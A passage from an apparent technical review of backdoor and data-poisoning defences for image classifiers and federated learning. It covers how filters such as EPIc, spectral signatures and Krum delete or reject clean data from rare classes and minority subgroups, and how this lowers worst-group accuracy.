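The left side is the odds that the example is poisoned. If missing one poisoned example does as much harm as deleting 100 clean ones, the defender should delete anything with odds above 1 to 100. The documents flagged in the web-text example have average odds of about 1 to 210, so under that assumption deleting all of them would do more harm than good. Deleting only the highest-scoring ones might still be worthwhile.

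By Bayes' rule, the odds depend on two things: how common poison is, and how much more often poisoned examples get a given score s than clean ones do. If ε is the poisoned share of the group that the example comes from, and L(s) is the ratio of the two frequencies, the rule becomes

L(s) > (C_clean / C_miss) · (1 − ε) / ε.

So the defender should require stronger evidence when poison is rarer, or when clean examples are more valuable.

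Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0, poisoned scores have mean 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Missing a poisoned example does as much harm as deleting ten ordinary clean ones, and deleting a clean example from a rare group does as much harm as deleting 20 ordinary ones. The table gives the cutoff the rule implies for a large class and for three kinds of rare group.

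| Group | Poison share | Mean clean score | Cutoff | Poison deleted | Clean data deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large class | 1% | 0 | 2.57 | 92% | 0.5% |
| Rare group with ordinary scores | 1% | 0 | 3.32 | 75% | 0.04% |
| Rare group that is mostly poison | 83% | 0 | 1.77 | 99% | 3.8% |
| Rare group with unusual scores | 1% | 3 | 8.79 | Almost none | Almost none |

Raising the value of a clean example from 1 to 20 moves the cutoff from 2.57 to 3.32. The filter then deletes less than a tenth as much clean data, but catches only 75% of the poison instead of 92%.

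A small class sometimes needs a stricter cutoff than a large one. In the third group, an attacker has added 250 poisoned examples to a class with 50 clean ones. Because most of the class is poisoned, the best cutoff is lower than for the large class, even though each clean example is worth more. At that cutoff, the filter would delete about two of the 50 clean examples and nearly all of the poison.

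The fourth group is difficult to filter because its clean examples score almost as high as poison, as those of a distant subgroup can under a spectral filter. Under the rule, the defender deletes almost nothing, which protects the group but also leaves in any poison that resembles it. Moving the cutoff doesn't help, because any cutoff that catches most of the poison would also delete many of the clean examples.

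The rule is harder to apply to real data because the defender has to estimate ε and L(s) without knowing which examples are poisoned, and can't give extra value to subgroups that nobody has recorded.

The harm from each missed poison or lost clean example also changes as the filter deletes more. Losing one of a label's 50 examples may matter little, while losing the last five could remove the label from the data. The first few missed backdoor examples may do no harm, as with the 57 pictures that survived the spectral filter, but somewhere above that number the attack starts to work. The rule is therefore a guide to the next deletion, and the defender would have to update the estimates of harm as the filter deletes more.

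### Treating clean deletions as free

Steinhardt and colleagues give an early example of a very strict cut, the 30% mentioned earlier. Their experiments combine the filter that uses distance from the class mean with one that measures distance only along the line between the two class means.

Such a strict cut makes sense in their analysis because deleting clean data does no harm there. To bound the harm from the worst possible attack, they assume that the model trains on all of the clean data, including examples the filter would have deleted, plus any poison that gets past the filter. A smaller radius gives the attacker fewer options without removing any clean data from the calculation, so a stricter cut can only improve the bound.

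A defender can therefore use their bound to compare attacks on a given filter, but not to decide how much clean data to give up.

Their experiments also show that this kind of filtering does not guarantee safety. They first gave the filters the true class means, which a real defender would not know. When the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, none of the attacks they tried raised test error above 4%, even with added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised test error from 12% to 23%. They attribute this to the reviews' many irrelevant features, which give the attacker more ways to stay within the filters' limits.

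When the filters had to estimate the class means from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error on the digits to 40%. The poison moved the means, which shifted the region that the filters accepted. At 5% poison or less, the digits remained safe. The protection from a removal threshold therefore depends on the dataset and on whether the attacker can influence where the filter sets the threshold.

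### What happens at the cluster-size limit

Tamang's experiments with activation clustering show how abruptly a size limit can fail. He relabelled 471 poisoned chest X-rays and added them to a class of 1,214, making 28.0% of the class poisoned. With a limit of 35%, the filter flagged between 466 and 471 of the poisoned X-rays in each of five training runs, and no clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it flagged nothing when half of the attacked class was poisoned.

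Those two results come from different datasets, but his other CIFAR-10 results allow a closer comparison. The next table gives averages over five runs, with the poisoned share of the attacked class calculated from the class sizes.

| Poison in CIFAR-10 | Poisoned share of the attacked class | Poison flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 0% |

The filter worked very well at 33%, just under the limit. The size limit is the obvious explanation for the failure at 50%, but Tamang did not check whether k-means still separated the poison from the clean pictures at that level. If it did not, a higher limit would not have helped.

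A higher limit would also delete more clean data. The smaller of two clusters never holds more than half of a class, so a limit of 50% would delete the smaller cluster of every class, poisoned or not. In eight of the ten clean classes that Chen and colleagues tested, that cluster held at least 37% of the examples. A defender who set the limit at 50% to catch an attack that fills half a class would therefore lose more than a third of most clean classes.

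A lower limit reduces false alarms but makes the filter easier to evade. If k-means separates the poison perfectly, an attacker can get past a 35% limit by adding about 0.54 poisoned examples for each clean one. That takes 2,693 pictures in a class of 5,000, but only 27 in a class of 50. The same limit therefore protects rare classes much less against poison, and the filter may also delete their clean examples.

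### Sweeping the threshold and the stopping time

Few experiments measure how attack success and harm to small groups change with the removal threshold. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured both for two defences on Waterbirds, with backdoor poison making up 1% of the training set.

The first was STRIP, which they used here to screen inputs to a model already trained with JTT, the method that repeats likely minority examples. STRIP overlays other pictures on an input and flags it if the model's prediction stays certain. They varied the certainty threshold and counted how many examples STRIP flagged in each group. No threshold caught the pictures with the trigger without also catching clean ones. They think JTT's strong regularisation contributed, because it makes the network less certain about all pictures. The result may therefore be less relevant to ordinary networks.

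The second experiment varied EPIc's stopping time. Because EPIc removes waterbirds on land at about the same rate as poison, stopping early would spare both, and stopping late would remove most of both. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested whether any stopping time would let JTT help the minority without helping the attacker. They first ran EPIc to flag suspected poison, stopping it at one of three points, and then trained with JTT without repeating any flagged example.

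In tests, JTT alone had a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% and an attack success rate of 20.4%. Using knowledge of the poison to stop JTT from repeating any of it changed these figures to 81.4% and 0.5%. So high worst-group accuracy and a weak attack were possible together, if the filter could identify the poison exactly.

When EPIc was used to select examples for removal, stopping later reduced both the attack success rate and worst-group accuracy. Getting the attack success rate below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 percentage points. Average accuracy stayed above 80% at every stopping time, so a defender who looked only at the average would have missed how much accuracy the smallest groups lost.

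This is the most direct measurement of the trade-off, but it covers only three stopping times, one dataset and one type of attack. It also differs slightly from a test of deletion, because the flagged examples stayed in the training set. Accuracy on waterbirds on land fell because JTT no longer repeated those examples. The attack also depended on JTT, so a defender who trained without it would face a weaker attack and have less worst-group accuracy to lose.

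## Effects on overall accuracy and on rare classes

Collateral removal matters only if it makes the retrained model worse, and early results suggested that it doesn't. Tran and colleagues ran their spectral filter on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, retrained the network on the remaining data, and measured its accuracy on clean test pictures. The next table gives three of their results, each with 250 poisoned pictures. For comparison, a network trained on the original, unpoisoned dataset scored 92.67%.

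| Attacker's label | Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering and retraining | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 92.27% | 92.64% | +0.37 |
| Cat | 92.45% | 92.24% | −0.21 |
| Dog | 92.17% | 93.01% | +0.84 |

The other results look similar. Accuracy rose in 21 of the 36 attack settings, fell in 14 and stayed the same in one. Average accuracy rose from 92.60% to 92.69%.

In these tests the attacker only added pictures, so an ideal filter would have returned the original dataset. The 92.67% score is therefore roughly what an ideal filter would achieve. The real filter did just as well, even though its budget required it to delete at least 3,500 clean pictures in half of the settings and 7,000 in the other half. This is good evidence that CIFAR-10 can lose 7–14% of its clean pictures with little effect on average accuracy, but much weaker evidence about rare data.

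### Why the average barely moves

A budget set as a count can remove every example of a small class, as the previous section showed, but CIFAR-10 has no small classes. Even with the larger budget, every class kept at least 4,250 of its 5,000 clean pictures.

Many of the pictures also have close substitutes. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained thousands of networks on random 70% samples of CIFAR-100, which is the same size as CIFAR-10 but has 100 labels. These networks averaged 72.3% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for networks trained on all the data. Deleting 30% of the data at random therefore lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, even though each label had only 500 pictures to begin with.

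The third reason is that clean accuracy, as Qi and colleagues define it, is an average over the clean data, so it can hide losses in small groups just as the false-positive rate can. Suppose a group makes up 50 of the 10,000 test pictures, and the model's accuracy on it falls from 80% to 20%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. In the experiments by Tran and colleagues, the accuracy of networks trained without any filtering ranged from 92.17% to 93.25%, so nobody would notice a drop that small.

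### The long-tail account

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offers a theory of why rare examples can matter more than you would expect from their number. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, show many species, in close-up, in foliage or in the sky. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning that a few subpopulations are common and many are rare. Such a dataset will contain many subpopulations that appear only once.

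A model usually has to memorise the label of such a one-off example to get it right, because nothing else in the data reveals it. If the example's subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, memorising the label helps the model with the whole subpopulation and lowers its error by an amount on the order of 1/n. If the subpopulation is far rarer, the model gains almost nothing. But a learning algorithm given one example of each kind can't distinguish them, so it has to memorise both to avoid missing the useful ones.

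Feldman turns this into a bound:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off training examples that the model gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it has appeared exactly once in the data. His numerical example has 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and failing to fit one of these adds about 0.47/n to the error. An algorithm that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible algorithm.

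Feldman's bound covers any learning algorithm, including filtering followed by training, though he does not discuss poison filters. Suppose a filter deletes 3,500 clean examples from this dataset, and the retrained model misclassifies every deleted one-off. If the filter chose at random, about 595 of the deletions would be one-offs, and they would add at least 0.6 percentage points to the error. If it deleted only one-offs, they would add at least 3.3 points, a minimum about six times as high.

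Real networks probably lose less than this, because the theory assumes that a model learns nothing about one subpopulation from the others. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how well such theoretical settings carry over to typical datasets. The theory may also understate the loss. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can help a model with new combinations of rare features, a benefit that Feldman's bound leaves out.

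### Measuring which examples matter

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory with two quantities. The memorisation value of a training example is the difference that its presence makes to the model's accuracy on that same example:

mem(i) = Pr[the model labels example i correctly, if trained with i] − Pr[the same, if trained without i].

If 95% of networks trained with a picture label it correctly, but only 20% of those trained without it do, its memorisation value is 0.75. The influence of a training example on a test example is the same difference, measured on the test example.

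Computing these values by leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on random 70% samples of CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on samples of ImageNet. Each picture is missing from about 30% of the samples, so they could reuse the same networks for every picture, comparing those trained with it to those trained without it.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training pictures had memorisation values of 0.3 or more. Deleting all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, roughly a third more than the drop of about 2.6 points from deleting the same number at random. One reason the difference was not larger is that, while some of the memorised pictures showed unusual but correctly labelled objects, others were mislabelled or made no sense.

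The effect was much larger when Feldman and Zhang picked out the useful ones. On CIFAR-100 they looked for pairs of a training picture and a test picture with the same label, where the training picture had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test picture. They found 1,015 pairs, covering 888 test pictures. For 774 of those, only one training picture had that much influence. They then deleted the training pictures in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set, and retrained:

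| CIFAR-100 test pictures | Trained on everything | Trained without the influential pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points, about two thirds of the drop from deleting 30% of the data at random. Nearly all of the loss was on those 888 pictures, and accuracy on the other 9,112 fell by only about 0.2 points. A poison filter with a false-positive rate of 2% could therefore noticeably reduce accuracy if it happened to delete the same training pictures.

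This is close to a worst case, because Feldman and Zhang used the test set to choose what to delete. CIFAR-100 also contains many near-duplicates, and the pairs of training and test images with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-copies or photographs from the same series. Deleting the training copy lowers the test score but removes little that would help the model with new photographs. But more than 80% of the influence values were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking objects from different sets of photographs.

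The effect depends heavily on the dataset. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same search found only 35 pairs. Feldman and Zhang attribute this to the low variety of the digits and the large number of examples per class. CIFAR-10 has ten times as many pictures per label as CIFAR-100, which may partly explain why the spectral filter did so little harm on CIFAR-10.

### Whether filters would choose these examples

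Deleting pictures by memorisation value is a way of pruning data by difficulty. The results are only indirect evidence about poison filters, which use other scores and may remove different pictures.

A side experiment by Feldman and Zhang suggests that filters based on representations may spare many memorised pictures. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100 and recorded each picture's representation just before the last layer. They then measured memorisation again, retraining only the last layer on those fixed representations. Only 38 pictures had memorisation values above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. They conclude that the full network had already placed memorised pictures close to others with the same label.

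A spectral filter or a clustering method applied to such a network might then fail to flag them as unusual. This could help explain the results of Tran and colleagues, though neither study measured the overlap. The protection should be weaker for a filter such as EPIc, which starts deleting examples early in training, before the network has memorised them.

### Tests on imbalanced data

In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve existing defences on imbalanced data. They kept one CIFAR-10 class large and shrank the other nine by a fixed ratio. If the large class has 5,000 pictures, a ratio of 100 leaves 50 in each of the others. The attacker took pictures from the small classes, added a trigger and relabelled them as the large class. Lin and colleagues also tested their own method, RPP, which flags a picture if random noise barely changes the network's predictions for it.

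The table shows four of the methods. Each cell gives the true-positive rate and then the false-positive rate, averaged here over ten attacks.

| Method | Balanced | Ratio of 100 | Ratio of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | 65% / 8% | 24% / 8% | 5% / 3% |
| Activation clustering | 66% / 11% | 15% / 2% | 0% / 2% |
| TED | 91% / 10% | 60% / 19% | 37% / 20% |
| RPP | 95% / 9% | 71% / 13% | 59% / 13% |

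The spectral filter and activation clustering failed mainly by missing poison. Their false-positive rates stayed the same or fell, which goes against the simple prediction that imbalance makes filters delete more clean data. However, the poison in these tests was hidden in the largest class, where it would have been a very small share of the examples. Lin and colleagues blame both the imbalance and the tiny number of poisoned pictures, and these results don't show how much each contributed.

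As predicted, TED, which follows each picture's activations from layer to layer, caught less poison while its false-positive rate roughly doubled. Lin and colleagues explain that imbalance distorts the activation patterns, which makes clean pictures from small classes harder to tell from poison. They give a similar explanation for STRIP, whose average false-positive rate rose from 17% to 21% at a ratio of 100.

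The average removal rate can also hide serious losses in small classes. At a ratio of 100, the nine small classes hold only 450 of about 5,450 pictures, or 8.3%. The spectral filter removes an average of 7.6% of clean pictures, or about 410. These could be nine tenths of the pictures in the small classes or a small share of those in the large class.

The imbalance in these tests is artificial, but Lin and colleagues also ran RPP on ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally imbalanced collection of wildlife photographs. RPP's false-positive rate was between 11% and 24%, depending on the attack. They warn that false positives may fall unevenly across classes, especially on underrepresented groups, if the clean data used to set RPP's threshold is not representative.

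These experiments measured detection, so they do not show how accurate a retrained model would be on each class. The change in overall accuracy would also depend on how balanced the test set is. Suppose filtering reduced a model's accuracy on one of the small classes from 40% to zero. Overall accuracy would fall by 4 points on a test set with equally sized classes, like the one Lin and colleagues used, but by less than 0.4 points on a test set as imbalanced as the training data. Accuracy on the affected class would fall by 40 points in both cases.

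Leaving the data unfiltered is also risky. In tests on MNIST, Lin and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned images produced a higher attack success rate as the data became more imbalanced. With extreme imbalance, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time when poisoned images made up only 0.3% of the data.

### When deleting clean data helps

Feldman's theory helps to explain when deleting a mislabelled picture improves the model. If the picture comes from a common subpopulation, plenty of similar pictures have the right label, so memorising its wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm. Deleting such pictures should help more in datasets with many labelling errors.

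One-off examples are different because the given label is the best information available, even if it might be wrong. In Feldman's model, label errors multiply the expected loss of accuracy from not fitting a one-off by κ, the probability that the given label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. With two labels and a 10% chance of error, κ is 0.8, and the loss in his example falls from 0.47/n to about 0.38/n. Deleting one-offs would therefore still reduce accuracy on average, unless their labels were little better than guesses.

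Ideally, a filter would delete mislabelled common examples and keep rare ones. This is difficult because, according to *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare subpopulations. On ImageNet, deleting both together reduced accuracy more than deleting examples at random, so the useful examples evidently outweighed the errors. In a dataset with more labelling errors, the opposite could be true.

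Duplicates are the safest examples to lose. If two near-identical pictures are both in the training set, a model can learn the label from either, so both have low memorisation values and deleting one should barely reduce accuracy. Some evidence suggests that easy examples are also safe to lose. Feldman and Zhang cite work by Toneva and colleagues, who found that examples a network never "forgets" during training tend to add little to accuracy.

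The spectral filter's results are not evidence of a benefit. The average gain of 0.09 points is too small to distinguish from chance, and even a real gain could have come from deleting the poison.

### Isolating the cost of collateral removal

A proper test would compare models trained on three versions of the same poisoned dataset. Researchers can build all three because they planted the poison themselves:

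1. **Ideal filter:** delete all of the poison and nothing else.
2. **Real filter's mistakes:** delete all of the poison, plus every clean example that the real filter flagged.
3. **Random deletion:** delete all of the poison, plus the same number of clean examples chosen at random.

Deleting all of the poison each time keeps missed poison from affecting the comparison. The accuracy gap between the first and second models is the total loss from collateral removal. The gap between the first and third is the loss from having less data, and the difference between these two gaps is due to which examples the filter chose. In Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet experiment, which had no poison, the corresponding figures were 3.4, 2.6 and 0.8 points.

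Comparing the filter with random deletion from the whole dataset would show whether it removes a larger share of rare-class examples than chance would. To study groups within a class, the researchers should instead randomly delete as many examples from each class as the filter does.

The experiment also needs repeated training runs. The accuracy of Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 networks had a standard deviation of about 0.28 percentage points between runs. With one run of each model, the difference in accuracy between two models has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so a real loss of half a point could easily go unnoticed. With 100 runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about 0.04 points. Measuring accuracy on a rare class also requires many test pictures, because with only 20, each picture changes the result by five percentage points.

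## Effects on minority subgroups

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues provide the best evidence on how a poison filter affects small groups. They counted how many examples the filter EPIc deleted from each group, then measured how much those deletions lowered worst-group accuracy. EPIc removed most of the smallest group along with the poison. The loss of accuracy was large in one setting and too small to distinguish from chance in several others.

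### The experiment

The researchers used Waterbirds and CelebA. With the poison included, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, and blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA. For the main CelebA test they trained on a random tenth of the dataset, which contains only about 140 blond men. They started each network from weights learned on ImageNet and tried three attacks:

- **Backdoor:** the attacker takes pictures from a large group, adds a small white square near the bottom-right corner, and labels them "waterbird" or "blond", the label of the smallest group. This poison made up 1% of the training set.
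- **Subpopulation attack:** the attacker relabels pictures from a large group without adding a trigger, to lower the model's accuracy on that group. This poison made up 2% and appeared only in the Waterbirds tests.
- **Gradient matching:** the attacker slightly alters pictures of waterbirds on land and keeps their correct label, hoping to make the network label five particular landbirds as waterbirds. This is the kind of attack EPIc was designed to stop. It made up 1% and also appeared only in the Waterbirds tests.

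The researchers compared three versions of EPIc to isolate the effect of losing minority examples. The first never deletes examples from small groups, the second is the published method, and the third deletes the small groups as early as possible. All three can still delete poison and examples from the large groups, so any difference in worst-group accuracy should come from how they treat the small ones.

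### Removal rates by group

In all four combinations of dataset and attack, EPIc removed about the same share of the smallest group as of the poison throughout training. By the time it had deleted nearly all of the poison, it had also deleted most of the smallest group. The large groups always lost a much smaller share. Landbirds on water, which make up 3.8% of Waterbirds, fell in between. The paper plots these rates as curves and gives no exact figures.

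As in the JTT tests, the overlap is more informative in the three combinations where the poison came from large groups than under gradient matching, where the poison was altered images of waterbirds on land.

EPIc also deletes a lot of data overall. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests with 500 poisoned pictures in *SAGE* (2026), which presents a competing filter, EPIc removed about 9,200 of the 50,000 training pictures, at least 8,600 of them clean. The competing filter, which relies on verified clean examples, removed fewer than 1,000 pictures and caught more than 480 of the poisoned ones. Part of the damage to small groups may therefore come from how much EPIc removes, and a more precise filter might spare more of their examples.

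### Worst-group accuracy

The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for every setting where the researchers compared the three versions. Each figure is the average of three runs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Training data and attack | Small groups never deleted | EPIc as published | Small groups deleted early |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of CelebA, backdoor | 54.8 ± 3.2 | 40.5 ± 4.5 | 34.8 ± 1.1 |
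| A fifth of CelebA, backdoor | 52.3 ± 1.6 | 43.1 ± 5.5 | 32.3 ± 2.7 |
| Half of CelebA, backdoor | 50.3 ± 1.9 | 46.4 ± 2.8 | 32.0 ± 0.8 |
| All of CelebA, backdoor | 45.9 ± 5.8 | 43.6 ± 3.0 | 37.7 ± 3.8 |
| Waterbirds, backdoor, 0.5% poison | 61.2 ± 2.1 | 57.6 ± 4.9 | 52.0 ± 8.1 |
| Waterbirds, backdoor, 1% poison | 59.0 ± 2.5 | 55.8 ± 6.0 | 50.7 ± 6.9 |
| Waterbirds, backdoor, 2% poison | 57.3 ± 2.5 | 57.0 ± 0.4 | 48.6 ± 7.6 |
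| Waterbirds, subpopulation attack | 59.1 ± 3.0 | 55.3 ± 3.2 | 48.1 ± 7.3 |
| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 50.2 ± 2.0 | 43.5 ± 7.8 | 44.3 ± 8.3 |

On a tenth of CelebA, deleting minority examples lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.3 points, while overall accuracy was 93.9% without the deletions and 94.0% with them. On Waterbirds, overall accuracy fell by 0 to 1.2 points, again reflecting almost none of the worst-group loss.

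With three runs per setting, some comparisons are much more convincing than others. The 14.3-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The main Waterbirds difference is 3.2 points with a standard error of about 3.8, so it is weak evidence by itself. But in all nine settings, the published filter did worse than the version that spares small groups. If the deletions made no difference and the settings were independent, this would happen about once in 500 tries. So EPIc's deletions very probably lower worst-group accuracy, but the size of the loss is much less certain.

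The loss on CelebA also shrank as the training set grew, from 14.3 points to 9.2, 3.9 and finally 2.3, possibly because more members of small groups remain after filtering a larger dataset. If EPIc deleted 90% of the blond men, 14 would remain in a tenth of CelebA and about 140 in the full dataset. The table only partly supports this explanation. Most of the narrowing came from the version that spares small groups, which fell from 54.8% to 45.9%, while the published version improved by only about three points. The researchers do not report removal rates for the larger training sets, so the cause is unclear. They describe the gap as persistent, which seems too strong for the full dataset, where the gap is smaller than its standard error.

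### What the comparison leaves out

None of these tests includes a network trained on the same data without a filter. The version that spares small groups is a high baseline, because it can delete hard examples from the large groups and so raise the minority's share of the remaining data. Elsewhere in the paper, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues trained networks on CelebA without a filter under the subpopulation attack, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 41.1% to 47.2%, depending on the amount of poison. The published EPIc scored 43.6% on the full dataset, within that range. The attack was different, and the training settings may have been too, but on full CelebA the filter quite possibly left the worst group no worse off than ordinary training would have.

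The researchers' method of choosing their final models probably makes the harm look smaller. From each training run, they kept the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. EPIc deletes examples gradually, so this rule could select an epoch from before it had deleted most of the minority examples. A defender without group labels could not choose a model this way.

It is also unclear how much protection the defender gained in return. The backdoor worked on at most 0.5% of test pictures under all three versions of EPIc, but it had worked about as rarely with no filter when JTT did not repeat the poison. JTT's heavy regularisation may have helped suppress it. In these tests, EPIc may have deleted minority examples to stop a backdoor that would mostly have failed anyway. Gradient matching succeeded on 2 of 15 target pictures under every version of EPIc, too few to tell whether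 the filter helped.

The results also cover only one filter that deletes training data. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a spectral filter or activation clustering, so the argument that those methods delete distant minority examples still rests on their mathematics and indirect evidence. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect filters that rely on small trusted sets to harm minorities too, as suggested earlier for confusion training, but they did not test this.

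The STRIP test described earlier did compare groups. But STRIP screens inputs to a finished model, so a false alarm denies a user an answer and leaves the training data intact.

A related result suggests that the problem is not limited to EPIc. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tests a filter that deletes training examples to protect privacy, using handwritten digits whose colour usually matches their label. The filter removed a larger share of the digits whose colour did not match, and accuracy fell more on those digits. The paper argues that this bias is to some extent unavoidable for any method that must limit memorisation. Poison filters have a different aim, but those that target hard or isolated examples may well select the same ones.

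### Federated learning

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current shared model to some of the participants, called clients. The clients train it on their own data and send back updates, which are proposed changes to the model's parameters, and the server averages them. The server never sees any training examples, so it can't delete suspicious ones. Its defences limit or reject unusual updates, so a small group can lose its influence on the model even though none of its data is deleted.

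Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round, and compared three defences with plain averaging:

- **Coordinate median:** for each parameter, the server uses the median of the proposed changes.
- **Trimmed mean:** for each parameter, the server drops the two highest and two lowest values and averages the rest.
- **SparseFed:** the server changes only 400,000 parameters per round, fewer than 5% of the total.

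The trimmed mean and the median can shrink or reverse changes that would help a minority. Suppose that three of ten clients hold pictures of a rare group. For some parameter, those three propose a change of +1.0, and the other seven propose −0.1. The plain average is +0.23, which moves the model in the direction that helps the rare group. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values is only about +0.08, and the median is −0.1, which moves the model the other way. These results would be the same if the three clients were attackers proposing the same change.

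The table shows the drop in percentage points under each defence compared with plain averaging. Clients held randomly assigned data in every row except the last, where only 10% of them held any minority examples. In the SparseFed rows, momentum means the server carries part of earlier updates into later rounds.

| Defence | Loss of worst-group accuracy | Loss of overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate median | 23.7 ± 7.3 | −0.2 ± 0.3 |
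| Trimmed mean | 45.7 ± 8.8 | 10.6 ± 3.5 |
| SparseFed, no momentum | 45.4 ± 27.7 | 11.0 ± 17.7 |
| SparseFed, with momentum | 42.7 ± 24.3 | 19.0 ± 14.6 |
| SparseFed, with momentum, minority data on few clients | 55.1 ± 21.6 | 12.3 ± 16.3 |

The clearest result comes from the median, which lowered the worst group's accuracy by almost 24 points while overall accuracy rose very slightly. This loss is larger than any in the tests of EPIc and, as in those tests, it does not show in the average.

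The trimmed mean harmed the worst group about twice as much, the opposite of what the invented example would suggest. It also lowered overall accuracy by 10.6 points, so part of the harm may come from the model training badly in general.

The SparseFed results vary too much to establish much more than that the worst group suffered. The standard deviation of the overall loss is larger than the loss in two of the three rows, and one or two failed training runs could produce figures like these. For the same reason, the 12-point difference between the last two rows is not good evidence that concentrating minority data on a few clients makes things worse.

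### Honest clients with rare data

Some defences reject a client's whole update, so researchers can see whose data the server ignores. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) studied attacks that use rare inputs, such as pictures of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck". It tested Krum, which keeps only the update closest to the others in each round, and Multi-Krum, which keeps several.

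In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the attacker and ten honest clients all held pictures of Southwest planes, but only the honest clients labelled them correctly. Krum discards nine of every ten updates in this set-up, so rejection in any one round is normal. But it never selected an update from any of the eleven during the whole of training, so the ten honest clients contributed nothing to the model. Multi-Krum selected the honest clients' updates occasionally, and only when several of these clients took part in the same round.

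A second experiment measured the effect on accuracy. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients and gave one honest client 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum excluded both the attacker and this client, and the finished model was poor at recognising WOW planes. Without a defence, the model recognised them much better but also learned the backdoor. The test was severe because each client's normal share is only about 560 pictures, so more than half of the honest client's data was unusual. Krum might have accepted a client with only a few rare pictures.

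Rejecting honest clients that hold rare examples can also help the attacker. Wang and colleagues found that the attack became weaker as honest clients held more of the rare pictures with correct labels, because training on those pictures partly erased the backdoor. A defence that ignores these clients loses that protection. When attackers kept their updates close to the current model, Krum sometimes accepted the backdoor and ignored honest updates, which made the attack stronger than it would have been with no defence.

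*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures these rejections in a form of federated learning designed to be fair to clients for whom the model performs poorly. Each client multiplies its update by its own loss, so clients with a high loss send larger updates and have more influence. A defence that rejects the largest updates will therefore tend to reject the clients that the method is supposed to help.

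One study simulated rounds with ten honest clients and four malicious ones, using four datasets, seven attacks and five random seeds. It measured how often each defence rejected the fifth of honest updates with the highest loss. H-nobs, which screens updates by size, rejected 22–36% of these high-loss updates, depending on the dataset, and caught 61–69% of the malicious ones. If it used its full budget of four rejections per round, it would have rejected about 13–16% of all honest updates, so high-loss updates were rejected at roughly twice the average rate for honest updates. Under the attack that was worst for high-loss honest updates, H-nobs rejected 70–92% of them.

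These mistakes are connected, because every rejection that misses an attacker removes an honest client's update. The paper's new defence, also called FUSE, shows this even though it did much better overall. Using 20 trusted examples per label, it caught on average at least 85.7% of malicious updates on every dataset and rejected at most 9.7% of the high-loss honest ones. On a dataset of news articles, however, the averages imply that all of its rejections of high-loss honest clients came under a single attack, where it rejected 68% of them. FUSE caught no malicious updates under one attack on that dataset, almost certainly the same one.

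Overestimating the number of attackers has a similar effect. In a test on handwritten digits, Sun and colleagues kept the budget at four rejections while reducing the number of attackers from four to zero. Accuracy barely changed, but the share of honest clients' loss-based weight that survived the screening fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case. Outside federated learning, a fixed removal budget similarly deletes clean data when there is no poison left to find.

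Honest clients also look more suspicious when their data differs a lot. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoor defences under those conditions. Its own method wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of honest clients, while the closest existing method that stopped attacks about as well flagged 31–32%. These are averages over all honest clients, so they do not show whether clients with minority data were flagged more often. The high-loss clients in *FUSE* are distinguished by an unusual mix of labels, so they are not a demographic group.

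### Sex, race and other demographic groups

As of October 2026, no published study appears to break down a poison filter's deletions by race, dialect or patient group. The closest result is the one for blond men in CelebA, a group defined by sex and hair color. A few other studies examine poisoning and demographic fairness together, but each lacks part of the comparison.

*FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used two datasets of records about people. COMPAS has 7,214 records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. AdultCensus has 45,222 records, and the task is to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training data in each dataset by flipping labels for one sex, choosing the flips that would lower accuracy the most.

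They then trained models with three existing methods for reducing unfairness between the sexes, with and without sanitising the data first. The sanitising step, which they call RML, uses a small trusted dataset to set the weight of each training record. It reduces the influence of suspicious records but does not delete them, so it is similar to a poison filter but not strictly one.

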